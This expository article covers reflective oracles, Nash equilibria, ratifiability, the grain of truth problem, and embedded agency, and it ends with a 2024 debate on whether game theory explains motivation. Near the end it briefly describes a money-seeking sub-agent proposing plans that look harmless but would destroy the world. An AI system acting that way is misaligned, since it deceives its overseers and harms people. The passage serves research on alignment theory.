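Reaching a Nash equilibrium also relies on the oracle answering each call independently, which keeps the players' actions uncorrelated. At a workshop in May 2015, Jessica Taylor and five other participants considered an oracle that draws a complete table of definite answers at random, so its answers to different queries can be correlated. The *MIRIx Stanford report* describes the result as a "joint Nash equilibrium". Each player's actions are best given the distribution of the other players' actions, but those actions may be correlated with each other and with the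 player's own. In Matching Pennies, such an oracle could make both players choose heads together half the time and tails together the other half. Each would still be choosing a best reply to an opponent who plays heads half the time, but the first player would win every round because the choices always match.

### From queries back to games

Fallenstein and colleagues also construct a game from a finite list of queries, and any Nash equilibrium of that game gives reflective answers to all the queries. The list must be closed, meaning that the machines on it make only queries that are on the list. The number of queries a machine makes in one run must have a limit.

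For example, the earlier machine M makes the query (M, 0.5) twice and outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*², where *x* is the probability that the oracle answers 1. In the game, the main player for this query chooses action 1 with a probability that represents *x*. The payoff for action 0 is 0.5, the threshold in the query. The expected payoff for action 1 should be 1 − *x*², because the player then prefers action 1 exactly when a reflective oracle would have to answer 1.

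To produce that payoff, the game includes two copy players, each of which has to choose 1 with probability *x*, independently of the main player and of each other. If the main player chooses action 1, the payoff is 0 when both copies choose 1 and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 − *x*². The main player's own action can't supply *x*, because whenever this payoff applies that action is 1, whatever the probability of choosing it was. There are two copies because M makes two independent queries.

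Each copy must choose 1 with the same probability as the main player. To ensure this, each copy plays a variant of Matching Pennies against an auxiliary player. The copy gets 1 if it matches the auxiliary player. The auxiliary player gets 1 if it matches the main player and differs from the copy. Suppose a copy chose 1 more often than the main player. Then the outcome where the copy chooses 1 and the main player chooses 0 would be more likely than the reverse, so the auxiliary player would do best to always choose 0. But then the copy would also do best to always choose 0, which contradicts the supposition. The same argument works in reverse if the copy chooses 1 less often than the main player, so the two probabilities must be equal at equilibrium.

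The main player must then be indifferent between 0.5 and 1 − *x*², which gives the same value of *x* as the oracle's conditions did, about 0.707. This game has five players. In general, a list of *n* queries whose machines make at most B calls each needs *n*(2B + 1) players, because each query needs one main player, B copies and B auxiliary players. Matching Pennies leads to two queries, and each comparison machine consults the opponent twice, once for each action, so turning the queries back into a game would produce one with ten players.

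For lists of this kind, any method of finding Nash equilibria also finds reflective answers, so the existence of reflective answers follows from the existence of equilibria, without an infinite-dimensional fixed-point theorem. The construction doesn't produce a full reflective oracle, which must answer infinitely many queries, including queries about machines with no limit on their calls.

### Whether oracles and equilibria match one to one

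The equilibrium of a two-player game depends on only two entries in the oracle's infinite table, so oracles that differ in other entries can give the same equilibrium. The theorem therefore doesn't establish a one-to-one correspondence between reflective oracles and Nash equilibria, though some defenders describe one in later debate.

Matching Pennies has a single equilibrium, but many reflective oracles produce it. The self-fulfilling machine is unrelated to the game and has three possible solutions, so at least three reflective oracles give the same answers to the players' queries. Machines that never halt allow still more variation in the oracle's answers, so there are infinitely many such oracles.

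The same oracle can even lead to different equilibria in the same game, depending on how the agents' code is written. In the coordination game, let Ann's actions be 0 for up and 1 for down, and Bob's be 0 for left and 1 for right. The same calculation as before shows that both must choose 1 with the same probability, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. Adding a useless instruction to both agents' code produces different comparison machines, which have their own entries in the oracle's table. A single oracle can therefore make the original pair play up-left and the modified pair play down-right, even though the payoffs are identical.

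If the agents' programs are fixed and the world program makes no oracle calls other than the agents' own, each Nash equilibrium corresponds to exactly one set of reflective answers to the players' queries, and vice versa. *Probabilistic oracle machines and Nash equilibria*, which announced a draft of the 2015 paper, used the looser word "equivalent". That is fair in the sense that one can construct equilibria from oracles and, for suitable finite lists of queries, oracle answers from equilibria.

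### Choices that survive being known

Philosophers had separately arrived at a similar requirement. Wolfgang Schwarz defines an option as ratifiable if it maximises expected utility on the supposition that the agent chooses it. Fallenstein and colleagues compare their conditions with a version that James Joyce and Allan Gibbard call self-ratification. An act self-ratifies if it still has the highest causal expected utility once the agent takes its own choice as evidence about the world. In Matching Pennies between players who predict each other accurately, the first player's choice of heads is evidence that the opponent has foreseen it and will play tails, so the first player would rather have chosen tails. Heads and tails both fail the test, but flipping a fair coin passes.

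Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, calls such a strategy "uniquely but weakly self-ratifying". It is the only strategy a player can adopt without regret, but a player who adopts it will think every other strategy would do just as well. Gibbard finds this strange. If heads for certain is as good as a coin flip, it is hard to see why a rational player must flip the coin.

Each player in the oracle model follows the oracle's answer rather than deciding to mix, and an indifferent player loses nothing by doing so. The probability of one half comes from the requirement that the oracle be right about every player at once. If the oracle answered 1 to the first player's query with probability 0.6, the second player would have a definite best reply. The first player would then have one too, so the oracle would be wrong to randomize its answer. This requirement explains the mixture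 but gives the player no reason to prefer it, so it leaves Gibbard's puzzle largely unsolved.

Gibbard instead suggests that two players, Dick and Jane, might each make a definite choice rather than randomise, as long as each has the right degrees of belief about the other. This reading of mixed strategies is usually an alternative to real randomisation, but the oracle model includes both. The oracle's answers are really random, and each agent's beliefs match those probabilities because its world program contains the other agent's actual code.

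### The same mathematics without a second player

Gibbard was replying to the philosopher Edward McClennen, who held that games against other rational agents call for a different kind of reasoning from games against nature. Gibbard disagrees, and gives a counterexample with no opponent. In it, smoking causes cancer only in people with a certain gene, and the same gene makes people reckless enough to smoke. Smoking is then evidence of having the gene, which is a reason not to smoke, while abstaining is evidence of lacking it, which suggests that smoking would be safe. If the chance of having the gene rises smoothly with the chance of smoking, some intermediate probability of smoking is uniquely but weakly self-ratifying, as in Matching Pennies. Gibbard concludes that the difficulty arises whenever a choice is evidence about something it can't affect, whether or not that thing is another player.

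The oracle agent's behavior confirms this in a problem from *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* (Halpern, 2018). An agent must choose between a red box and a blue box, and an accurate predictor has put $1,000 in whichever box it expects the agent not to choose. To model this with the oracle, let action 1 be taking the blue box, and let the predictor be a program that queries the oracle on whether the agent takes the blue box with probability above one half. If the oracle answers 1, the program puts the money in the red box. Otherwise, it puts the money in the blue box.

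Let *z* be the probability that the predictor gets the answer 1, and let the money have utility 1. The agent's expected utility is *z* from the red box and 1 − *z* from the blue. If *z* is above one half, the agent always takes the red box, so the predictor's query must get the answer 0 and *z* is 0, a contradiction. If *z* is below one half, the agent always takes the blue box and *z* is 1, which is also a contradiction. Therefore *z* is one half, which is possible only if the agent takes each box half of the time. These are the equations of Matching Pennies, although the predictor has no utility function.

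The way these agents reach equilibrium is the best support for the claim that players need no special status. The agent has no list of opponents and no separate rule for dealing with them. It uses the same procedure whether it is reasoning about a sum of money, a predictor or another agent, and the equilibrium follows because the oracle is accurate about all of them.

Schwarz objects that a rule restricted to ratifiable options often gives no recommendation in the troublesome cases. Halpern proves that a ratifiable act always exists if the agent can randomise without losing utility and randomising provides no evidence beyond that provided by the acts it mixes. His proof uses Kakutani's theorem, and the oracle's existence proof uses the infinite-dimensional form of the same theorem. He also shows that without the second condition there may be no ratifiable act. In his example, the predictor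 puts the money in the red box whenever it expects the agent to randomise at all. An agent that mixes should then take the red box for certain, an agent that takes the red box for certain should take the blue, and an agent that takes the blue should take the red.

The oracle agent never faces this situation, because no oracle machine can be that predictor. If one could, the agent would have no utility-maximising choice, but a reflective oracle exists for every collection of machines and always gives the agent one. The predictor would have to distinguish a probability of exactly 0 or 1 from one slightly above 0 or below 1, and a machine can't use a reflective oracle to test reliably for an exact probability. The guarantee of a best choice therefore depends on there being no such predictors in the agent's world.

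Randomising must also not reduce an agent's utility. Halpern and Rafael Pass showed that rock, paper, scissors has no equilibrium if randomising lowers a player's utility even slightly. A player who randomises could avoid that loss by choosing a best reply to the opponent's most likely action, but if neither player randomises, at least one would gain by switching. The oracle agent has no such loss, because its utility depends only on the outcome and not on whether it queries the oracle.

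## Agents that must learn the game and each other's strategies

So far, each agent has had a true world program, which contains the rules of the game and the other agents' code. Players seldom know that much about each other. They have to infer the others' strategies from the actions they see, while the others do the same. Reflective oracles also help in this setting, with a problem that economists posed in 1993.

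### A grain of truth

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked when players who learn about each other end up in a Nash equilibrium. Their players repeat the same game forever and see all past actions. A strategy is now a rule that gives the probability of each next action after every possible history of play. Each player knows their own payoffs and starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the strategies the others might be using. The players update their priors by Bayes' rule and maximise expected utility, giving later rounds less weight. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play then approaches a Nash equilibrium if each prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. They called this condition a grain of truth because the probability can be tiny.

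A player can learn to predict its opponent even if it starts by giving the opponent's true strategy a tiny probability. Suppose that probability is 1/1000. The player's forecast for any sequence of actions is then at least 1/1000 of the sequence's true probability, however long the sequence is. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* restates a bound on the player's total error. If the error in each round is the expected natural logarithm of the true probability divided by the forecast, the total over all rounds is at most the logarithm of 1000, about 6.9. If the opponent always plays heads, each forecast of one half for heads adds about 0.69 to the total, so the player can make that forecast at most nine times.

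The other agents are learning too, so each agent's prior must include strategies that are themselves best responses to a prior. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about the class. Wyeth and colleagues mention two classes that don't help. A class containing only the strategies of one Nash equilibrium contains its own best responses, but leaves the agents nothing to learn. The class of all strategies is uncountable, so no prior can give every member a positive probability.

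### A small class that works

Kalai and Lehrer use the example of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting always earns a player 1 more in the current round, but the other player may respond by defecting in later rounds.

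The class contains only grim-trigger strategies, which cooperate at first and defect forever once the opponent has defected. All but one also cooperate only until a set round and then defect forever. The remaining strategy has no set round, so it never defects first.

The best response to any prior over this class is also a grim trigger. After any defection, every strategy in the class keeps defecting, so the player should too. Before that, the player should cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon. For example, a patient player who is sure the opponent will first defect in round 10 should defect from round 9. That earns 3 in round 9 and 1 in round 10, while waiting until round 10 earns 2 and then 1. Two players who reason like this either cooperate forever or eventually both defect forever.

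Leike and colleagues point out that if Tit for Tat is added to the class, the class no longer contains the players' best responses. Tit for Tat starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last action. Against it, a player can end a run of mutual defection by cooperating once, so this may be worth trying on an opponent who might be using it. No grim trigger would do so, and neither would Tit for Tat, which waits for the other player to cooperate first. Adding the missing best response would change the players' beliefs and so their best responses, which might again be outside the class. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* puts it, the class has to be a fixed point, already rich enough to contain the optimal agents defined over it.

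### What the impossibility theorems rule out

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, in many repeated games, no class of strategies can meet four conditions at once. Wyeth and colleagues list them as follows:

- Learnability: each player learns to predict the others' actions.
- Caution and symmetry: simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails, give another strategy in the class.
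- Purity: for every strategy that randomises, the class has a deterministic counterpart, which only takes actions that the original gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
- Consistency: each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

The theorem applies to games in which no action is always at least as good as the alternatives, and in which the payoff a player can guarantee with a fixed action is lower than the payoff the opponents can hold them to. In Matching Pennies, a fixed choice guarantees only 0, but a player who flips a coin gets at least one half on average, whatever the opponent does. The theorem doesn't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is always better within a round, so the grim-trigger class isn't a counterexample.

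Matching Pennies also shows why the conditions conflict. Suppose the first player uses a deterministic strategy S. By symmetry, the second player's class contains a version of S that beats S in every round. If the second player uses that version, the first player eventually learns to predict it, and should then match it instead of continuing with S. So S was not a good response to the first player's beliefs. The argument extends to strategies that randomise because, by purity, each has a deterministic counterpart.

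Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) found a different obstacle in games like Matching Pennies when a small random number, drawn from a continuous range, is added to each payoff. Rational players randomise only when two actions have exactly equal expected utility, which now has probability zero, so they make definite choices. If they learned to predict those choices, at least one would exploit the other, so they can't both be rational and predict each other correctly. Foster and Young concluded that such players almost surely fail to learn to predict each other and do not reach a Nash equilibrium.

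### Solomonoff induction and AIXI with a reflective oracle

Work on the oracle approached the same problem from the theory of prediction. Solomonoff induction, on which AIXI is based, is an idealised way to predict a sequence of bits. It combines the predictions of every program that could be producing the sequence, giving shorter programs more weight. Like AIXI, it is more powerful than any of the programs it uses, so none of them can represent a world that contains another predictor of the same kind.

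In their paper on reflective variants of both methods, Fallenstein and colleagues replaced the programs with oracle machines. Each hypothesis is a machine that reads the sequence so far and outputs the next bit. The predictor draws a machine at random according to the weights and uses the oracle to turn it into one that always halts. It keeps this machine with probability equal to the machine's probability of producing the sequence so far, and otherwise draws again. It then outputs the next bit from the machine it kept.

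For example, suppose the only hypotheses, equally weighted, are a fair coin and a machine that always outputs 1, and the sequence so far is 11. The predictor always keeps the constant machine but keeps the coin only a quarter of the time, so it ends up with the constant machine with probability 0.8. It therefore predicts a 1 with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which matches Bayes' rule.

The predictor is now itself an oracle machine, so its hypotheses can include worlds that contain it. One such world always outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns lower probability. An ordinary predictor would be wrong every time, but Fallenstein and colleagues showed that the reflective predictor converges to perfect predictions in any world that an oracle machine can compute, including this one, where the perfect prediction is a probability of one half for each bit.

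Reflective AIXI adds actions and rewards, and its hypotheses include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs. In a talk on the paper, Fallenstein and colleagues said that an agent that learns it is in such a world "roughly" plays a Nash equilibrium. The paper stated that the best strategy is computable with the oracle, but Leike and colleagues were the first to prove it. A comment on *single bit reflective oracles are enough* points out that the method of drawing and rejecting machines only works if a program can estimate the weights to any desired accuracy, which is impossible for the weights usually used in Solomonoff induction.

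### A class that contains its own best responses

The class that solves the grain of truth problem consists of all strategies that an oracle machine can compute with a given reflective oracle. A player needs a list of these strategies to give each one a positive prior probability.

No program can list exactly the ordinary computable strategies. The proof is by diagonalization: given such a list, the strategy that does the opposite of the *n*th strategy in round *n* would be computable but missing from the list. With a reflective oracle, we can list all the oracle machines and let the oracle complete those that don't halt. The list then contains only strategies, including every strategy computable with the oracle.

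The contrary strategy is no longer a problem. In round *n*, it queries the oracle on whether machine number *n* would choose tails with probability above one half, and does the opposite of the answer. This strategy is itself an oracle machine, so it is on the list, at some number *k*. In round *k* it queries the oracle about itself, like the liar machine, and plays heads and tails with equal probability.

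A player who doesn't know which strategy on the list an opponent is using can represent its beliefs as a mixture of them all. The mixture must dominate every member, giving each history at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the member gives it. If the weights add up to 1, the weighted average has this property and an oracle machine can compute it. The usual Solomonoff weights are harder, because they add up to less than 1 and a program can only approach them from below. Predicting the next action requires dividing by the probability of the history so far. If a program can only approach that probability from below, it can't approach the quotient from below.

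Wyeth and colleagues get around this with a machine, Q, that knows its own code. Let *w*ᵢ be the weight of strategy Sᵢ. After a history *h*, Q outputs action *a* with probability

Σ *w*ᵢ × Sᵢ(*h*) / Q(*h*) × Sᵢ(*a* | *h*)

where Sᵢ(*h*) is the probability of the actions in *h* under strategy Sᵢ, and Q(*h*) is their probability under Q itself, after the oracle has completed it. This isn't circular, because Q(*h*) concerns only actions already taken, and Q estimates it by binary search without running itself. Multiplying the formula by Q(*h*) shows that Q gives the longer history at least the weighted sum of the probabilities that all the strategies give it. This is at least *w*ᵢ times the probability under any one Sᵢ, and completing Q can only increase Q's share. So the completed machine dominates the whole class and is also a member of it.

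The last step is to show that a best response to these beliefs stays in the class. Because later rounds count for less, a machine can estimate an action's expected utility to any accuracy by looking far enough ahead. But it can't detect an exact tie from estimates, so the player compares two actions with a single oracle query, as in a one-shot game. Here the expected utilities cover all future rounds. The resulting strategy is a best response, and an oracle machine can compute it. It is therefore on every player's list, and every player gives it positive probability.

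Leike and colleagues note that a deterministic best response always exists too, but that it is typically not computable with the oracle.

The same construction extends the earlier result, about players who know each other's code, from single moves to games of any length. Their strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means each player would also act optimally after histories that never occur, such as a defection that nobody commits.

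### Bayesian players in a known repeated game

Wyeth and colleagues say that the 2016 paper by Leike and colleagues did not formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem entirely correctly. The 2016 paper suggested that the oracle could satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, without proving this or explicitly constructing the class of strategies. It also claimed that each player must know that the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers, so they were partly correcting their own work.

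In the corrected result, each player knows the game's rules and their own payoffs, and uses the dominating mixture as their belief about each opponent. They don't need to know the others' payoffs or whether the others are rational. All players then have a grain of truth, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. For any ε > 0, there is almost surely a round after which play closely resembles an ε-equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy.

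In Matching Pennies between players who care almost only about the current round, this means that both eventually randomise roughly half and half without being told to. Wyeth and colleagues observe that a Bayesian whose opponent in rock, paper, scissors usually chooses rock would naturally choose paper rather than the equilibrium mixture. But if the opponent is learning too, the habit of playing rock won't last. Once both players predict each other accurately, neither can have a habit that the other could profitably exploit.

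Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the class because the class violates the theorem's purity condition. If a deterministic strategy in the class is number *n* on the list, the contrary strategy is certain to do the opposite of what that strategy does in round *n*. The contrary strategy therefore has no deterministic counterpart in the class.

Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because the game has to be computable, which rules out adding arbitrary real numbers to its payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues add that the players' beliefs include machines that sometimes fail to halt. The oracle determines how these machines are completed, which lets it make two actions exactly equal in value. This answer is weaker than the answer to Nachbar because there are only countably many computable payoffs, so a random draw from a continuous range almost never gives one. The oracle's players can learn to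 play any computable version of the game, but Foster and Young's result about randomly drawn payoffs still stands. How much this matters depends on whether one thinks of payoffs as numbers that someone could write down or as physical quantities that could take any value.

### Players who do not know the game

A grain of truth is no longer enough if the players don't know the game. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayesian players who don't know that they are playing Matching Pennies, or even that there is another player. Each chooses between two actions and receives a reward of 0 or 1. The first repeats the cycle heads, heads, tails forever and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds.

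Either could win every round by changing strategy, but both have dogmatic priors. Each thinks that any departure from its routine will very probably lead to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever. Even one third is better than that, so neither player experiments or finds out that its belief is false. Both priors give positive probability to the truth, and both players correctly predict the rewards of their routines, but they can infer little from this about what would happen if they acted differently.

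This can't happen if the players know the payoffs. The second player would then know that flipping a coin wins half the time whatever the opponent does, so it would not settle for one third.

Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, a method for balancing experiment against reward. The player draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, then updates its beliefs and draws again. Each trial lasts until the remaining rounds carry only a small fraction of the weight that all future rounds carried when the trial began. If each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, half of that weight is gone after 7 rounds and 99% after 44. The fraction shrinks over time, so later trials last longer.

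With Thompson sampling, a player with a dogmatic prior sometimes draws a hypothesis without hell and departs from its routine to act on that hypothesis. The result gives the player evidence about whether hell exists. Earlier work had shown that, for a single agent with a suitable class of hypotheses, Thompson sampling makes the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best achievable shrink to zero on average.

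Wyeth and colleagues show that Thompson sampling is computable with the oracle if a machine can estimate the weights on the hypotheses and those weights add up to 1. So if all players use Thompson sampling, each player's hypotheses include its actual environment, with the other players in it. The single-agent theorem then applies to each player, so for any ε > 0, the probability that the player's strategy is within ε of a best response converges to 1. This holds for any computable game, including one that never repeats, even if the players start out unaware of each other. A program can also approach these strategies by successive guesses.

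### What the convergence results leave open

The result for unknown games is weaker in one way than the result for Bayesian players in a known game. The Bayesian players' approximation to equilibrium almost surely holds permanently after some round. With Thompson sampling, the probability of a bad strategy in a given round goes to zero as the rounds go on, but a player may still have a bad strategy infinitely often. For example, this almost surely happens if a player's strategy is bad in round *t* with probability 1/*t*, independently of other rounds, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... is infinite. Neither result gives a number of rounds by which a player can expect to be near equilibrium.

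In an unknown game, players also don't learn what would happen after histories that never occur. Leike and colleagues point out that their equilibrium is therefore not subgame perfect, and say this is unavoidable because nobody can learn about parts of the world they never interact with. For example, a player may be deterred forever by a threat the other player would not carry out.

Experimenting can also do permanent harm. The theorem compares a player's prospects with the best still available after what has already happened. If an experiment leads to a real hell, where every action earns 0, the player counts as optimal from then on because no other action would earn more. The dogmatic Bayesian never takes that risk. Thompson sampling guarantees good choices in the long run from wherever the player ends up, which may be a situation a more cautious player would have avoided.

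The results also do not determine which equilibrium the players reach. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as an example. Two players using Thompson sampling may not learn to cooperate, because constant defection is also a Nash equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

### Agents that also predict themselves

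Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google propose a different kind of learner in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agent has beliefs about universes, each of which includes a complete account of the agent's own behavior, whereas the players so far have beliefs only about their surroundings. The agent therefore predicts its own actions along with everything else. When it acts, it learns something about which universe it is in, possibly including how other agents behave.

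The difference matters most in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. A causal decision theorist holds the copy's choice fixed. If *c* is the probability that the copy cooperates, cooperating earns 2*c* on average and defecting earns 3*c* + (1 − *c*) = 1 + 2*c*, so defecting is always better by 1. Meulemans and colleagues use evidential decision theory, which treats the agent's own action as evidence about the world and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given that evidence. If the agent thinks the other player will match its choice with probability *s*, whichever choice it makes, cooperating earns 2*s* on average and defecting earns *s* + 3(1 − *s*) = 3 − 2*s*. Cooperating is better if *s* is above 3/4, and for an exact copy *s* is 1.

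The agents still need a grain of truth, but their hypotheses are now about universes that contain agents like themselves. Meulemans and colleagues meet this requirement in two ways. The first extends the class of hypotheses based on reflective oracles to whole universes. The second replaces the oracle with a reflective universal inductor, a predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can consult. An oracle answers queries about what machines output, and a predictor must then be built from those answers. With the inductor, agents consult the predictor directly, and its predictions must be consistent. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an inductor exists.

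In repeated games, these agents converge to an approximate form of what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. Copies of an agent can therefore cooperate, even though cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. If the agents don't know the rewards or can't see each other's actions, they reach a weaker, correlated version of the equilibrium.

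In a known repeated game, ordinary Bayesian players with a grain of truth approach a Nash equilibrium. For the embedded agents, a grain of truth guarantees only a subjective equilibrium, in which each agent does well by its own beliefs. An agent may cooperate because it thinks that defecting would mean its opponent also defects. If it never defects, it never gets to test that belief. Meulemans and colleagues need further conditions to prove convergence to an embedded equilibrium, in which the agents' choices are also best given how similar they really are.

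These results also show that the earlier agents play Nash equilibria because the oracle makes their predictions of each other consistent and because they follow causal decision theory. Agents with equally consistent predictions but a different decision rule can play strategies that are not a Nash equilibrium.

How often such agents would cooperate depends on their priors. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent acts just like an ordinary Bayesian if its prior treats its own behaviour and its surroundings as independent. They also prove that a Solomonoff prior never treats them as independent, because a universe in which several agents share code has a shorter description than one in which each agent's code is different. But the dependence may be too weak to make an agent cooperate. With the payoffs above, an agent that thinks its opponent is 60% likely to make the same choice as it does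 expects 1.2 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting, so it still defects.

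## The objection that this is not a theory of motivation

Every agent described so far starts with a way of scoring outcomes and picks the action with the highest expected score. Some have to learn the game and the other players' strategies, but none has to acquire preferences or work out how good an outcome is. Critics therefore think the model leaves out motivation, because it doesn't explain how something made of ordinary matter comes to want things or how its wants lead it to act.

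One critic made this objection in 2024, in an online debate about AI. Another participant had claimed that any AI able to reshape the world as autonomously as humans do must behave approximately like a game-theoretic agent, which maximises expected utility and accounts for others who do the same. The critic disagreed, citing the theory's history more than the behaviour of current AI systems.

### A model that was supposed to become realistic

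The usual support for the claim is a group of results called coherence theorems. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known one in the 1940s. If an agent's preferences among gambles meet a few conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. One condition is that preferences don't run in a circle. Someone who prefers Oslo to Paris, Paris to Rome and Rome to Oslo might pay a small fee each time to swap a plane ticket for one they prefer, and end up with the original ticket and less money. The argument is that capable agents will get rid of such preferences because they lead to losses.

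On this view, an agent doesn't need to contain an explicit utility function. One participant in the debate argued that as an agent gets better at resolving conflicts among its desires, utility maximisation predicts its behaviour more accurately. Another pointed out that this claim is empty unless something limits what the utility function can be about, because otherwise even a rock maximises the utility of behaving like a rock. The theorems are only informative about agents that care about the future state of the world. People also care about their own actions, and many won't lie even when a lie would help them and nobody would find out.

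The critic's main argument was about method. About ten years earlier, researchers had hoped to develop a theory that predicted how advanced AI would behave. They planned to start with an ideal utility maximiser and add realistic details one at a time, as a physicist first calculates how a ball rolls down a smooth slope and then adds friction. According to the critic, they got stuck as soon as they tried to put the agent inside its world. The difficulties were too many and varied for one theorem to remove, which suggested to the critic that the starting point was wrong. Expected utility might be a good approximation only for agents that are largely separate from their surroundings.

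### Four problems for an agent inside the world

Demski and Garrabrant survey these difficulties under four headings: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment.

Decision theory usually looks for the action with the highest score, which assumes that each action has a score. An embedded agent that knows itself well enough may know in advance which action it will take, and then it has trouble working out what the alternatives would have led to. If it is certain that it will take a $10 bill rather than a $5 bill, it gives taking the $5 a probability of zero, so calculating what to expect given that it takes the $5 means dividing zero by zero.

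Reasoning by proof can even lead an agent to make the worse choice. Suppose the agent wants only money and searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof of such a statement with *x* greater than *y*, and otherwise takes the $10. Now let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

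If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. Both halves of P would then be true, the second because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true whatever follows. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, one can prove the statement. So P does have a proof, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5. More thinking doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent never takes the $10 and sees what happens.

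The problem of embedded world-models arises because the agent is smaller than its world, so its hypotheses don't include the truth. Many guarantees about Bayesian learning assume that they do, and therefore don't apply. The agent also needs to be uncertain about logical facts it hasn't had time to work out, and to move between descriptions of the same thing at different levels of detail. When it revises its picture of the world, it may find that its goal is defined in terms of things that don't exist in the new one.

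Robust delegation concerns an agent that builds a more intelligent successor to pursue its goals, or improves itself. The first agent must find a way to trust something it can't fully predict. The successor has to learn goals from a predecessor that is inconsistent, easy to manipulate and less intelligent than it is.

Subsystem alignment is about conflict within a single agent. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that wants to save the world creates a sub-agent to make money for that purpose. The sub-agent cares only about money, so it might propose plans that look profitable and harmless but would destroy the world. An agent can also create such a subsystem by accident if it searches a large enough range of possible solutions and some of them are agents.

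Demski and Garrabrant credit reflective oracles with solving the problem of how an agent can model a world that contains agents as powerful as itself. The oracles have no obvious bearing on delegation or on conflict between subsystems, the two areas most concerned with where an agent's goals come from and whether they stay the same.

Demski and Garrabrant don't draw the critic's conclusion in their survey. They describe the four areas as entangled parts of a single problem, and they take AIXI as both an inspiration and a contrast. They feel they really understand how an agent outside its world works, and they want the same kind of understanding of an agent inside it.

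### Deciding as an event in the world

Another participant in the 2024 debate thought researchers could keep the game-theoretic agent if they gave it a better model of the world. The universe seems to divide into layers of subsystems that interact only a little, which is why a driver can think about cars and traffic lights and ignore atoms. An agent could use an abstract model built from such parts and work out the details only where a decision depended on them. It would still be a perfect game-theoretic agent, but its choices would be defined over this model rather than directly over the world. The participant expected this to solve the problems of the agent's size, its reasoning about itself and its judgements about actions it doesn't take.

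The critic agreed that this would be an improvement, but answered that game theory itself assumes an agent outside the world, because it assumes that deciding has no side effects. In a payoff table, a player's result depends on the actions chosen and not on how anyone chose them. For a physical agent, deciding takes time and energy, so a driver who thinks for too long about a turn misses it. Deciding can also give information away, as when a poker player's long pause reveals a difficult hand. The critic concluded that a better world-model would not be enough without a new account of motivation.

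A defender then brought up the reflective oracle as a way to remove the outside assumptions from game theory. The defender stressed that the oracle's randomness exists in the world and is not just someone's uncertainty, and argued elsewhere that game theory needs such randomness to avoid infinite loops. Another commenter disagreed, citing the economists Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger, who had derived Nash equilibrium from conditions on what players know and believe, without requiring anyone to randomise.

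The critic replied that the oracle model still lacked what an embedded theory needs, and made three complaints.

- **Utility is the target.** The oracle agent compares the expected utilities of its actions and takes the better one. The critic thinks utility should instead be a working part of a process that repeatedly reinforces behaviour. A dog that has had treats for sitting may come to sit out of habit, without first working out whether a treat will follow.
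- **The utilities are known in advance.** The oracle agent has a table that lists the utility of every outcome before it starts to deliberate. The critic thinks that agents have to search for this information. Someone choosing between two careers can't look up how good each would be, and may find out only by trying one.
- **Computation costs nothing.** The agent settles its choice with a single query, however long it would take to simulate what follows from each action.

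In the critic's view, the oracle changes how agents predict each other but keeps the classical account of what motivates them. A fully embedded theory would have to differ fundamentally from classical game theory, and would probably not use utility functions at all.

### What the critic would use instead

As a replacement, the critic suggests research into combining a successor to Cartesian frames with an embedded theory of motivation, probably some form of active inference. The critic offered no worked-out model.

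Cartesian frames are Garrabrant's way to describe an agent without fixing in advance where it ends and its environment begins. A frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of ways the environment could be, and a rule that assigns a possible world to each pair. The same worlds can have many frames. In one frame for the coordination game, Ann is the agent, her options are up and down, and Bob's choice is the environment. In another, Ann and Bob are a single agent with four options. The critic values this flexibility but would prefer a theory that needs no boundary at all.

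In active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, an agent has a model that predicts what it will observe. It can reduce the mismatch between prediction and observation by changing the model or by acting on the world until the prediction comes true. Preferences are treated as predictions, so an animal whose model predicts that it will be warm moves into the sun. Perception, learning and action are therefore parts of one process, which presumably attracts a critic who wants motivation to be part of the world's ordinary workings.

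This process depends on a loop in which an agent's actions change what it observes next, and so what it learns. In the AXRP podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit uses this loop to compare active inference with language models. A model's output can change the world when people publish it or act on it, but he says the model learns from those effects slowly or not at all. He and his colleagues ask what would happen if this feedback became faster.

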